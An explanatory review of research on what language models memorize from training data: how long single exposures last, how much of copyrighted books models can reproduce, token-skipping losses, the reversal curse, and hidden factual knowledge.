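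Fifty steps later, the average cross-entropy per token was 0.039 lower for the Harrington passage and 0.044 lower for the Nicol passage in the models that had seen them. The gain appeared at all eight starting points and made each token about 4% more probable on average. Multiplied over the Harrington passage's 194 tokens, the gain made the whole passage about 1,900 times as probable, which is still far too small an increase for a model to recite it.

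At the end of training, Speck and Shepard detected no gain for either passage. This result is weaker for Nicol, because its final measurements varied more. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a final gain of 0.025 for Harrington or 0.079 for Nicol, so it would very likely have detected the Harrington gain if all of that gain had lasted, but it could easily have missed the full Nicol gain. It might also have missed a lasting gain of 0.01 per token, which would make the whole passage about seven times as probable.

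By the end of training, changing one training sequence had separated a model's parameters from those of its unchanged twin by 44% of the distance between two models with different random starts. The gap between twins was nearly the same whichever of the three texts the changed model had received. Changing a single example can therefore move the parameters a long way without leaving a detectable record of the example's content.

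We would expect such a loss from the gradual decay that Chang and colleagues measured, but Speck and Shepard tested only a narrow case. Their models were very small, and the exposure came about 2% of the way through training. They also added the passage measurement after seeing their main results.

Wei and colleagues provide better evidence that a model can retain something it saw only once. In their models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy of each question raised accuracy on three sets of test questions. Near-duplicates elsewhere in the corpus can't easily explain this, because the researchers chose at random which questions to insert, and the ones they left out were just as likely to have near-duplicates. However, they inserted the copies throughout training, so some appeared shortly before it ended, leaving little time for their effect to fade.

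Retention can depend heavily on when a text appears in training. Wei and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter model forgot texts that appeared only in the first quarter of training, but it memorized more when all the copies appeared in the last quarter than when they were spread across the whole run.

The type of text also affects how long a model retains it. Orhan exposed a 6-billion-parameter model to the study texts three times, then trained it on up to 100,000 batches of news sentences. Its recall of the original sentences fell steeply within about ten updates and then declined slowly, and at the end it could still complete some of them almost perfectly. Its recall of random words and characters fell to chance after about ten updates, though it could still distinguish the random word strings it had studied from new ones. Because the model had three exposures, and they were again strong ones,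 this doesn't show that a model would retain a sentence for as long after seeing it once.

None of these experiments tested a model with more than 13 billion parameters. Larger models learn more from each exposure, but developers also train them on much larger corpora, so the effect of a single exposure has more time to fade. In their review of the field, *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) agree with Huang and colleagues that what looks like memorization from one exposure is often reconstruction. They add that nobody can yet reliably predict which sequences a large model will memorize before training it.

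### Why a few copies are sometimes enough

Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, published in September 2026, examine why some rare texts survive training when most do not. Every update changes the model's loss on every text, including texts that are not in the batch. They split each contribution to that change into three factors:

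change in loss = −(sensitivity of the text × size of the update × alignment).

Sensitivity is how strongly the loss on the text reacts to changes in the parameters. Alignment is the cosine of the angle between the update and the direction that would lower that loss fastest. It is 1 when the update lowers the loss as much as possible, 0 when the update has no effect on the loss, and −1 when the update raises the loss as much as possible.

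One study used Pythia checkpoints to compare 32 recited texts, 32 recollected texts and two control groups of texts that the finished model could not reproduce. It simulated an update on each text together with a batch of other training data. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the alignment between a text and its own update was 0.3 to 0.4 for recited texts, about 0.25 for recollected texts and about 0.18 for the controls. Memorized texts therefore gained more from an update of a given size.

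Updates from other training data worked against the recited texts through most of training, but had almost no average effect on the recollected ones. Eichin and colleagues conclude that recited texts need many copies because training keeps damaging what the model has stored about them. Recollected texts can be retained with few copies because other updates mostly do not affect them.

This explains how a text could last without repetition, but not why the model memorized those particular texts. Other updates also had almost no average effect on the rare texts in the control group, which the model failed to memorize. The researchers selected the recollected texts because the finished model could reproduce them, so the group was less likely to include texts if other updates had done more to weaken the model's memory of them.

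The model also may not have learned the recollected texts mainly from the counted copies. In their data, its loss on these texts was already lower than on the controls after about 1,000 steps, less than 1% of training. If a text has five copies at random points in training, the chance that any of them falls in the first 1% is about 5%. For most recollected texts, the early advantage must therefore have come from something else, such as near-duplicates or easily predicted wording. Eichin and colleagues removed repetitive sequences and code from their sample, but this would not remove ordinary boilerplate.

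They also couldn't reproduce 10–20% of the sequences earlier researchers had listed as memorized, probably because of tiny numerical differences between computers. A model that is close to reciting a text can get one token wrong and then produce something quite different. This may explain why some of the texts Duan and colleagues studied disappeared and resurfaced. In their experiment too, the model's loss was much lower on the hidden texts than on texts it had not memorized, which suggests it was often close to reciting them.

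### When storing a single example improves accuracy

Vitaly Feldman argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020) that a classifier, a model that assigns labels to examples, may have to memorize examples it saw only once to be as accurate as possible. He reasoned from the fact that many kinds of data have a long tail of rare types.

Suppose that a program learns to name birds from 10,000 labelled photographs, and that 1,000 of the species appear only once. Half of these species are rare, each appearing in about one photograph in 10,000. The other half are extremely rare, each appearing in about one in a million. Among the next 10,000 photographs, about 500 would show species from the first group and five would show species from the second. If the program needs the stored example to name such a bird, ignoring every species it saw once would mean about 505 fewer correct answers, lowering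 its accuracy by about five percentage points.

The program has seen each species exactly once, so it can't predict which ones will come up again. To benefit from the 500 useful examples, it has to store every example, including those that will never be useful. Feldman shows that the lost accuracy is at least the number of one-off examples that the learner gets wrong, multiplied by the average frequency of their types. In the bird example, that is 1,000 × 0.00005, or 5%.

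The argument applies most naturally to facts a model can't work out from others. If users will ask about a birthday that appears once in the corpus, the model can answer reliably only if it stored the date. It doesn't need the wording of the page, so the argument does little to explain why a model would memorize whole passages. Huang and colleagues also point out that the texts language models recite are mostly neither rare nor noisy, unlike the examples in Feldman's theory.

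Feldman's result also concerns what a learner would gain by storing such examples, and doesn't show that gradient descent will store them after one exposure. Developers usually train image classifiers on the same data many times, so a photograph that appears once in the dataset may still produce dozens of updates. A language model trained on its corpus once gets a single update from a fact stated once, however useful that fact would be later.

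## Why does a model hold one book almost whole and little of another?

A language model can recite some books nearly from beginning to end and hardly a line of others, even when all of them came from the same collection. A model can rarely recite a passage it saw only once in training, so the most likely cause is the number of other copies and quotations of each book in the training data. But nobody has counted those copies, and models trained on the same books differ widely in how much they can recite.

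The best evidence comes from a natural experiment with Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 200 of these books on 14 models whose parameters anyone can download. Ten of the models, Pythia and nine versions of Meta's Llama, were trained on Books3, so absence from the training data can't explain why one of them holds one book and not another.

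### The probability of the next 50 tokens

Cooper and colleagues take a passage of 100 tokens, give the model the first 50, and calculate the probability that it continues with exactly the next 50. This extraction probability is a product of 50 numbers:

p = P(token 51 | tokens 1–50) × P(token 52 | tokens 1–51) × … × P(token 100 | tokens 1–99).

The model can choose only from its 40 most probable tokens at each step, so p is zero if any true token falls outside them. The researchers don't need to generate any text, because running the passage through the model once gives all 50 probabilities.

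Even if a model gives each of a passage's 50 tokens a probability of 90%, its probability of producing the whole passage, p, is only 0.9<sup>50</sup>, or about 0.5%. Cooper and colleagues count a passage as memorized if p is at least 0.1%, or about once in 1,000 attempts. Reaching that threshold takes an average probability of about 87% per token.

The test covers a whole book with a sliding window, starting with the first 100 tokens, then taking the 100 tokens starting ten characters later, and so on to the end. *The Great Gatsby* has 270,870 characters, so it yields about 27,000 overlapping passages. The overlap matters because a model may continue a passage from one starting point but fail from another a few words away. A book's coverage is the share of its characters that fall in the second half of at least one memorized passage.

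The researchers checked the threshold on four books published in 2025, after Llama 3.1's training data ended. The only passages that passed were copyright notices and popular quotations. All other passages in Emily Henry's novel *Great Big Beautiful Life* fell short by a factor of at least a trillion.

### The same books in different models

Llama 3.1 70B's coverage was 96% for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and 81% for *1984*. The edition of *1984* in Books3 includes a foreword and an appendix that the model had not memorized, and Cooper and colleagues conclude that it holds effectively the whole novel. The model's coverage was above 50% for 15 of the 200 books and below 2% for 126.

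Those counts overstate how common memorized books are in Books3, because the researchers picked half of the 200 books by hand, many for their popularity. When they drew passages at random from the whole collection, the same model had memorized only about 0.6% of them. That average alone doesn't show that the model holds a few books almost whole.

The table shows coverage for eight of the books. The developers of DeepSeek and Qwen have not said whether they used Books3.

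| Book | Pythia 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 1 65B | Llama 3.1 70B | DeepSeek V1 67B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.4% | 2.6% | 35% | 96% | 12% | 58% |
| *On Liberty* | 2.4% | 23% | 73% | 91% | 9.5% | 81% |
| *Pride and Prejudice* | 0.9% | 57% | 73% | 84% | 33% | 27% |
| *1984* | 1.9% | 16% | 67% | 81% | 13% | 31% |
| *Ulysses* | 0.1% | 0.6% | 1.6% | 76% | 0.4% | 0.9% |
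| *The Alchemist* | 0.7% | 2.9% | 12% | 49% | 3.9% | 5.8% |
| *Beloved* | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.9% | 13% | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Larger models usually hold more of a book. The seven models with at most 14 billion parameters each covered about 3% or less of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. But size explains only part of the variation, since coverage of the same book ranged from 12% to 96% among the six models with 65 to 72 billion parameters.

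Models also differ in which books they hold best. Llama 1 65B holds nearly twice as much of *1984* as of *Harry Potter*, while Qwen holds more of *Harry Potter*. The share of *Ulysses* held rose from 1.6% in Llama 1 65B to 10% in Llama 2 70B and 76% in Llama 3.1 70B. All three Llama models trained on Books3 and are nearly the same size, so the cause must be something else Meta changed, in the rest of the corpus or in the training procedure. Meta has disclosed too little for outsiders to tell which.

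No model held more than 0.5% of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, who sued Meta for training on his books. Cooper and colleagues conclude that courts would need to test each book on each model to learn whether the model contains a copy. They therefore consider class actions, which treat many authors alike, a poor fit for such claims.

### Reciting a whole book

A model with high coverage of a book may still be unable to recite it without help, because each test first supplies 50 tokens from the book. To test recitation with less help, Cooper and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B only the words "Mr. and Mrs. D" from the opening of *Harry Potter* and let it continue. They used beam search, which follows several continuations at once (here eight) and keeps the most probable. The model wrote 50 tokens at a time, with up to 3,000 tokens of its own earlier output as the prompt. When its output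 ended at the end of a chapter, the procedure inserted the next chapter number.

The result was a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book. It scored 0.992 on a measure of similarity where 1 is a perfect match, and most of the differences were in formatting. The same procedure recovered no text from *Sandman Slim*.

### How much a low score can hide

Low coverage can also mean that the 50-token prompt was too short. When Cooper and colleagues prompted Llama 3.1 70B with 800 tokens instead, its coverage of *Beloved* rose from about 12.5% to nearly 80%. But in *We Were Eight Years in Power*, a book of essays by Ta-Nehisi Coates, they could not extract a stretch of about 45,000 characters at any prompt length they tried.

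The 0.1% threshold misses even more memorized text. *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* sets a separate threshold for each of four books from Books3. Each threshold is the probability of the most probable passage in a book that the same author published after Llama 3.1's training data ended, with quotations from older works removed. Passages from the older book count as memorized if their probability is higher than the threshold. The thresholds range from 10<sup>−27</sup> to 10<sup>−21</sup>, which corresponds to an average probability of about 29–38% per token.

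| Book | Coverage at the 0.1% threshold | Coverage at the book's own threshold |
|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | 10% | 69% |
| *The Hunger Games* | 14% | 53% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | 14% | 31% |

In the fourth book, *Killer Instinct*, only one passage exceeded the threshold. The contrast between these four books therefore remains under a far more sensitive test, but the model holds two to seven times as much of the other three as the 0.1% threshold showed.

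Most of this extra memorization would never appear in the model's output. Someone would need about 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> attempts to have a 95% chance of producing a passage with a probability of 10<sup>−21</sup>, which would take almost seven times the age of the universe at 1,000 attempts per second. The model could reproduce about 12% of *The Da Vinci Code* with a more realistic limit of 100,000 attempts per passage.

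### Copies and quotations outside Books3

If Meta repeated Books3 during training, it presumably repeated all 200 books equally often. That could help explain why one model holds more than another, but not why Llama 3.1 holds *Harry Potter* and hardly any of *Sandman Slim*. That difference could come from extra copies of particular books, such as other editions and pirated copies on websites, or from quotations in reviews and essays. Cooper and colleagues report that Llama 3 trained on books from LibGen, another pirate library, which probably added copies of some titles.

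The list of memorized books fits this explanation. The 15 that Llama 3.1 70B mostly holds are all famous, including four Harry Potter novels, two books by Tolkien, and out-of-copyright classics such as *Frankenstein*, which any website may post in full. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 holds 57% of *Pride and Prejudice* and under 3% of *Harry Potter*. Wei and colleagues found with their Hubble models that smaller models need more copies to memorize a text, so we would expect this gap if the corpus had far more copies of Austen's novel than of *Harry Potter*.

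Famous books could also be easier to memorize for another reason, such as simpler prose, though that would hardly explain *Ulysses*, which is notoriously hard to predict. Comparing passages within one book avoids much of this problem, because the author is the same and Books3 contains every page equally often. The seven largest models, from four developers, had all memorized the same two passages of *Beloved*. Both contain famous quotations, and Cooper and colleagues confirmed that many websites repeat them.

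A model can even hold such passages without training on the book. The developers of Phi 4, a Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters, trained it mostly on synthetic text and say they left out whole copyrighted books. When Cooper and colleagues tested it on *We Were Eight Years in Power*, it passed in only four small places, all widely repeated quotations, including one from the King James Bible and one from Barack Obama's speech to the 2004 Democratic convention. Llama 3.1, which did train on the book, also gave these passages high probabilities, but it may have learned them mainly from other sources.

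This is good evidence that copies elsewhere explain why models hold particular quotations. The evidence for whole books is more circumstantial. Cooper and colleagues could not trace where the memorized text came from, and without Llama's full corpus nobody can check how many copies of *Harry Potter* it contained. The causal evidence comes from controlled experiments like Hubble.

A book's fame also doesn't reliably predict how many copies of it a corpus contains. *Ulysses* was famous and free to read online long before Meta trained Llama 1, yet the largest Llama 1 model holds almost none of it.

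### A training rule that skips tokens

Developers can also change how much a model memorizes by changing what they train it to predict. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, describe two models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, which Swiss universities and the country's supercomputing centre trained on 15 trillion tokens. To discourage recitation, they replaced the usual cross-entropy with a version called the Goldfish loss, which leaves some tokens out of the score:

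loss = −(1/|G|) Σ G<sub>i</sub> ln P(x<sub>i</sub> | x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>i−1</sub>).

Here x<sub>i</sub> is the token at position i. G<sub>i</sub> is 1 if that token counts and 0 if the rule skips it, and |G| is the number of tokens that count. The model still reads a skipped token when it predicts later ones, but it is not updated on its prediction of the skipped token. Apertus skips 2% of tokens on average.

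A hash function determines which tokens are skipped. It turns the preceding 50 tokens into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same 50 tokens, so training skips the same tokens in every exact copy of a passage. If the choice were random each time, a token skipped in one copy would probably count in the next, and after a few copies the model would have trained on every token in the passage.

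Suppose a story contains the words "she left the letter on the kitchen table" and the rule skips "kitchen". However often the story appears, the model is never trained to predict "kitchen" at that point. When it recites the story, it has to guess that word, and if it writes "dining", the rest may drift from the original. A 500-token passage has about ten such skipped tokens. A model with a 50% chance of guessing each one correctly would get all ten right about once in 1,000 attempts.

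To test for memorization, Hernández-Cano and colleagues inserted passages from Project Gutenberg's copyright-free books into the training data between 1 and 128 times. They then gave the trained models the opening of each passage and compared the next 500 tokens the models generated with the original. Their main score is the longest series of tokens that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed, as a share of the original's length. Even unrelated texts share many words in the same order, so the score is never near zero.

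Given the first 500 tokens of a passage, the 70-billion-parameter model scored 0.178 on passages it had never seen and 0.188 on passages it had seen 128 times. The longest exact match was about five tokens for the unseen passages and about six for the repeated ones. The model often fell into repetitive loops when it always chose the most probable token, and these loops could have artificially lowered the scores. The researchers repeated the test with random sampling, which mostly avoided the loops, and again found almost no difference between seen and unseen passages.

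The models still largely recited 22 of the 10,672 inserted passages, all from works such as Shakespeare's plays, Keats's poems, the Bible and the US Constitution. These works also appear all over the web, often with different line breaks. An extra line break changes the hash, so the model can train on a token in one version that the token-skipping rule skips in another. Near-duplicates can therefore defeat the rule, much as they defeat a search for exact copies.

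The result doesn't show how much the loss contributed. Measuring that would require training a second full-size model with ordinary cross-entropy, and the first one used about 6 million GPU hours. Dilution may have helped too, since 128 copies in 15 trillion tokens is about 15 times sparser than the 64 copies in 500 billion tokens that one of the Hubble models received. The models also trained on at least 3 trillion more tokens after the last insertion, so forgetting may also have contributed. But among the best-remembered passages, those inserted earlier scored higher than those inserted later, which is the opposite of what forgetting would produce. The two sets contained different texts, so this is only weak evidence against forgetting.

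The short exact matches also suggest that interruptions at the gaps don't fully explain the model's limited recall. A model that had memorized everything between the gaps should continue correctly for about 50 tokens before reaching the first one, but Apertus did so for only about six. Either skipping tokens also weakens a model's memory of the surrounding text, or the model would have memorized little from 128 exposures even under the ordinary loss.

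This doesn't show whether Apertus learned the facts in the inserted texts, because the test measures only shared wording. A model that had learned the whole plot of a story but retold it in different words could score no better than one never trained on the story. The model can still learn facts under this loss, which trains it on 98% of tokens. A name that the loss skips in one sentence will usually count in another, where the preceding 50 tokens are different.

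Repetition did have some effect. When the 70-billion-parameter model generated the most probable token at each step, its continuations of passages it had been trained on 128 times contained about 40 more distinct tokens than its continuations of unseen passages, so their variety was closer to that of real text. Apertus also learned many facts from its corpus as a whole. After further training to follow instructions, the 70-billion-parameter version correctly answered 67% of a set of multiple-choice questions about Switzerland, slightly more than Qwen3-32B, a model from Alibaba.

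## Why can a model recite a text and fail a question about it?

A model can recite someone's biography word for word and still fail to say where that person was born. This happens when the model has learned the birthplace only as the words that come next in that text, without connecting it to the person's name. The clearest evidence comes from small models trained on biographies of invented people. Experiments with larger models and real documents show a similar but weaker effect.

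### One biography or five

In 2023, a year before their capacity experiments, Allen-Zhu and Li used similar biographies of 100,000 invented people. One of them, Anya Briar Forger, was born on October 2, 1996 in Princeton, attended MIT, studied communications and worked for Meta in Menlo Park. A program wrote each biography in six sentences, one for each of these attributes, always in that order. It chose a template for each sentence from about 50 options. Only the first sentence contained the person's name, and the others used a pronoun.

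The researchers trained a model with 124 million parameters only on these biographies, going through them 540 times. Given a biography up to the start of an attribute, the trained model predicted the next token correctly more than 99% of the time. The researchers then fine-tuned it (trained it further on a narrower task) to answer questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?" They tested it with the same questions about the other half. The model had memorized these people's biographies but had never seen questions about them.

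The model answered 9.7% of these questions correctly. It could handle the form of the questions, because it could learn to answer them almost perfectly for the people in the fine-tuning data. Most of its score comes from two of the six attributes. The model got 33% of the birth dates right, and it could have got 13.7% of the employers' cities right by always answering New York. Averaged over all six attributes, those two would contribute 7.8 of the 9.7 points. A model more than five times as large, trained for 1,350 passes, also failed.

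Allen-Zhu and Li then varied the biographies, keeping the model and the training settings the same.

| Biographies of each person in the training data | Accuracy on the untrained half |
|---|---|
| One, with sentences in the standard order | 9.7% |
| One, with sentences in a random order | 4.4% |
| Five, with the same sentences in different random orders | 70% |
| Five, with different wordings in the standard order | 41% |
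| Five, with different wordings and random orders | 96.6% |

Repeating the person's full name in every sentence also helped, as did adding a French translation.

### What the model connects to the name

To find out why variety mattered so much, Allen-Zhu and Li examined the models' internal activity as they read a biography. At six points, each just before an attribute, they trained a simple classifier to predict all six attributes from that activity. In the model trained on single biographies, the classifier for the employer was right at most about 2% of the time until the words immediately before the employer, where it reached almost 100%. In the model trained on five varied and shuffled biographies, the employer classifier was right almost every time at the first point, when the model had read Anya's name but none of her attributes.

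A model that has to predict "Meta" can use everything earlier in the text. If Anya's birth date, birth city, university and field of study always come before her employer, they identify her as well as her name does. The model can lower its cross-entropy by learning that the person born on October 2, 1996 who studied at MIT works for Meta. But a question about Anya's employer contains only her name, so that association doesn't help. When the sentences come in a random order, the employer sometimes comes before the other facts, and the model can predict it only from the name. This also explains the 33% for birth dates, which came straight after the name even in the single biographies.

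In a second test, the model read only a person's full name, and the researchers trained classifiers to predict the attributes from that. The classifiers' accuracy closely tracked the fine-tuned model's accuracy on questions. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that fine-tuning can teach a model to state attributes it already connects to a name, but may come too late to create the connection. They recommend that developers rewrite rare but important documents in several ways before the main training.

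### Help from other biographies and from questions

A model can learn to answer questions about people with only one biography each if it sees several versions of other people's. Allen-Zhu and Li added a second group of 100,000 people, whom they called celebrities, with five varied and shuffled biographies each. The original people kept their one biography each, in a random order. After fine-tuning on questions about only the celebrities, the model answered 86.8% of the questions about the original people, up from 4.4% without the celebrity data. It had apparently learned from the celebrities' biographies to connect attributes to names, and did the same for everyone else. Adding general text from Wikipedia and books instead did not have this effect.

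We therefore can't tell from a document alone whether a model can answer questions about it, because that may depend on thousands of other documents about different people.

Questions in the training data can also make up for a lack of variety. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half of the people into the training data from the start, the model correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half, even though the data contained only one biography per person. With more natural biographies written by a Llama model, it answered 77.7%. The model first learned the answers to the questions in its training data, then the biographies of the same people, and only later the biographies of everyone else. The mix was far from realistic, since 80% of its entries were questions. Only 2% of the original Llama model's training text came from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer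 sites.

### Facts learned in one direction

Rewording a fact doesn't help a model answer every kind of question about it. Berglund, Tong and colleagues showed this in *The Reversal Curse* (2023) by fine-tuning OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on facts about invented celebrities. One was that Daphne Barrington directed *A Journey Through Time*. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, but the name and the description always came in the same order.

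The model gave the right name for 96.7% of new prompts containing the description when the description had come first in training, and for none when the name had come first. In the second case, the right name was no more probable than a randomly chosen one, so the model had not even partly learned the reverse. Training on other facts in both orders, as examples of the pattern, made no difference. The model could easily infer "B is A" when "A is B" was in its prompt, so the problem was not a general inability to reverse facts.

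Berglund and colleagues suggest that the cause is how each update changes the model. Training on a sentence that starts with Daphne Barrington's name makes the model better at predicting the description from the name, but no part of that update depends on predicting the name from the description. Their experiment used fine-tuning, but Allen-Zhu and Li found the same failure in models trained from scratch. Those models could almost never give even a person's first name when given all six of the person's attributes, unless some attributes came before the name in the training data.

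The evidence from real facts is less controlled. Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it could name a parent 79% of the time. When they gave it those parents' names and asked for the child, it could answer for only 33%, even with ten attempts at each question. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 to withhold information about private people, but Llama models without such training showed the same imbalance.

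The same thing happens with memorized prose. When Allen-Zhu and Li gave GPT-4 sentences from *Pride and Prejudice*, it produced the next sentence 65.9% of the time and the preceding one 0.8% of the time.

This problem mostly doesn't affect well-known facts, because people write them in both orders. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, argue that the problem persists even when models train on trillions of tokens, because rarely mentioned facts may appear in only one order. They trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, leaving names intact, and the models became much better at reversed questions. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) reports success from changing only the training data and keeping ordinary left-to-right training. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026)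 found in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* that models that pass such tests may still store the two directions separately.

### Using a fact that the model can state

A model that can state a fact when asked may still do poorly at other tasks that use it. In their companion paper, Allen-Zhu and Li took a model that could give almost everyone's birth date and fine-tuned it to tell whether people were born in an even-numbered month. This only required sorting twelve months into two groups, but after 10,000 examples the model was right 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When its training also included answers that stated the month first, and it answered that way, it was right 94% of the time.

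Comparisons were harder. The researchers gave each of 100 fields of study an arbitrary rank and asked the model which of two people had the higher-ranked field. After training on 50,000 people, the model was right 54% of the time when it answered immediately, and over 99% when it first wrote down both fields. GPT-4 also did little better than chance when it had to say immediately which of two people born between 1900 and 1910 was older. These results are from 2023. Current models often write out such steps before they answer, so the limit matters most when a model has to answer immediately.

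Varied wording can help here too. O'Neill and colleagues taught Qwen3 models invented facts, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. They asked whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. Lenient grading gave a model credit for stating the relevant fact, while strict grading also required it to conclude that the vessel would melt. Models trained on a repeated statement scored 26 to 28 percentage points lower under strict grading than under lenient grading, and those trained on varied examples scored 3 to 4 points lower.

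Repeating the statement more did not consistently make the models better at applying the facts. Some of the varied examples gave consequences of the fact, so they might have resembled the test questions. But the gap also shrank to about 5 points when the training examples only asked the model to recall or rephrase the fact. Varied wording therefore seems to help a model apply a fact even without examples of applying it.

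### From invented people to real documents

The biography experiments leave out several things that should help a real model. A web corpus has many people with varied biographies, like the celebrities in the experiment, and plenty of questions and answers. Real attributes are easier to guess than random ones, and a fact repeated hundreds of times on the web usually appears in many wordings. We therefore expect failures like the one with Anya mainly for material that people copy verbatim, such as boilerplate or a passage from a book.

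However, the corpus contained only biographies, as in the capacity experiments, which makes the task easier than it would be in practice.

Experiments with real documents suggest that variety still matters, but paraphrases alone help much less than they did with the biographies. In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on Wikipedia articles that answer 3,449 obscure questions. Before this training, the model could answer only 7% of the questions, although it had presumably already seen the articles.

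| Further training on | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The articles, repeated | 16% |
| Paraphrases of the articles | 26% |
| Questions and answers generated from the articles | 48% |
| Study material of many kinds | 66% |

For the last row, a model generated its own strategies for studying each article, such as putting events on a timeline or relating a fact to others, and then used them to write training text. Training on that text produced a model as accurate as the original was with the right article in its prompt. Adding more paraphrases soon stopped helping, probably because there are only so many ways to paraphrase an article.

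*Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, by Lee, Huang and colleagues (September 2026), helps explain why earlier studies disagreed about paraphrases. Chang and colleagues had found that identical copies taught models more than paraphrases did, while Allen-Zhu and Li had found the opposite with the biographies. Lee and colleagues trained OLMo 2 models on 36 research papers, court opinions and medical case reports too recent to be in the models' original corpus. With small batches, a repeated document soon made the models worse, and paraphrases delayed this. With large batches, the other text in each batch had a similar protective effect, so paraphrases added little. Allen-Zhu and Li had used small batches of 96 sequences, and Chang and colleagues had used large ones of 2,048.

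Rewriting the documents as blog posts, textbook chapters and forum answers helped even with large batches. The table shows the results after Lee and colleagues resumed the original training of the 7-billion-parameter model for 100 steps, with batches of 1,024. The multiple-choice questions asked either for facts stated in the documents or for conclusions that follow from them. The last column gives the log probability of phrases from the original documents.

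| Text added to the training data | Stated facts | Conclusions | Log probability of original phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before the 100 steps) | 34.3% | 41.3% | −16.3 |
| Original documents, repeated | 37.2% | 42.1% | −10.0 |
| Originals and nine paraphrases of each | 37.5% | 41.7% | −10.3 |
| Originals, paraphrases and rewritten versions | 40.3% | 49.2% | −9.6 |
| Rewritten versions only | 42.3% | 50.9% | −12.0 |

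Of the four trained models, the one trained only on rewritten versions did best on the questions and worst at predicting the original phrases. All four saw the same amount of relevant text, and the rewritten versions contained the tested phrases less often than the originals. The gains were modest, though, and a 1-billion-parameter model hardly benefited from the rewritten versions.

Wei and colleagues found a similar split when they trained two further Hubble models on paraphrased biographies instead of identical copies. Overall, testers could extract fewer personal details from these models. But when testers supplied only a person's name, the 8-billion-parameter model gave the details more accurately than the one trained on identical copies. We would expect this if paraphrases strengthen the connection between the name and the details, while identical copies strengthen the sequence of words.

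### Concise facts and meaningless repetition

Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues tested in *FictionalQA* (2025) whether plain lists of facts make better training text than prose, as they might if what matters is connecting a fact to a name. They had GPT-4o invent 100 events, write a structured fact sheet for each, and turn the sheets into news articles, blog posts, encyclopedia entries and other web-like documents. They then trained Llama and Gemma models on either the fact sheets or the documents, mixed with 19 times as much ordinary web text.

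Models trained on the fact sheets memorized them fastest but improved least on multiple-choice questions about the events. Models trained on the varied documents improved more. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of style, because there were far fewer fact sheets and the models saw each one much more often.

The models also improved on questions about events that the researchers had left out of training, almost as much as on questions about events they had trained on. Kirchenbauer and colleagues could not separate learning the facts from learning what GPT-4o's fictional documents are generally like. Some of the improvement on such tests may therefore come from better guessing. The biography experiments prevent this by using random attributes, but this makes them less realistic.

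A model can still learn to use facts it has seen repeated in only one form if it is later trained on questions about some of them. Wu, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, had language models memorize invented pairs of names joined by a meaningless token, as in "Gene Finley [X] Cody Ross". They then fine-tuned the models on ordinary questions about some of the pairs, such as who Gene Finley's mother is. This taught the models what the token meant, so they could answer questions about the remaining pairs, in new wordings and in other languages. The result held for eight models with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters.

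Researchers had a 1.5-billion-parameter model memorize 100 pairs of books and authors, then fine-tuned it on questions about 50 of them. After three passes over the pairs before fine-tuning, the model answered 35% of newly worded questions correctly. After ten passes, it answered 98% correctly. It still answered about 75% correctly when fine-tuned on just one question about one well-memorized pair. More memorization made these facts easier to use, whereas Anya's biography remained unusable however often the model saw it.

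The two results are compatible. In the pairs, only a name and the token came before the answer, so the model had no birth date or university to rely on instead. It had also trained on a large corpus beforehand, which probably taught it to connect facts to names, much as the celebrities' biographies did. Models that memorized the two names without the token could not generalize in this way. Reversal remained difficult. After the 1.5-billion-parameter model had memorized who was whose mother, Wu and colleagues trained it on reversed questions about some of the pairs, but its accuracy on the others rose from zero to only 26%.

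## Do models hold facts that they fail to state?

Models often hold facts that they fail to state. A model that answers a question wrongly may still state the fact when completing an article, pick the right answer from a list, or reach it after some reasoning. Researchers have found this hidden knowledge both by measuring a model's internal activity and by comparing its answers to different questions about the same fact. It is harder to tell what the internal measurements detect.

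### Ranking an answer that the model doesn't give

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues define knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. They collect plausible answers to a question and use the model to give each one a score. The model's knowledge of the fact is then

K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs of one right and one wrong answer).

A question can have several right answers, such as "NYC" and "New York City". If K is 1, every right answer outranks every wrong one.

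K depends on where the scores come from. An external score uses only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability that it produces the answer, or that it calls the answer correct when asked. An internal score can use any activity inside the network. If an internal score gives a clearly higher average K than every external score, Gekhman and colleagues conclude that the model has hidden knowledge.

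The study tested versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions. Each question asked for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a book's author, because these answers are hard to guess. For each question, the study sampled 1,000 answers from the model and added the correct one if the model had not produced it. The study's internal score came from a probe, a classifier applied to the model's activity.

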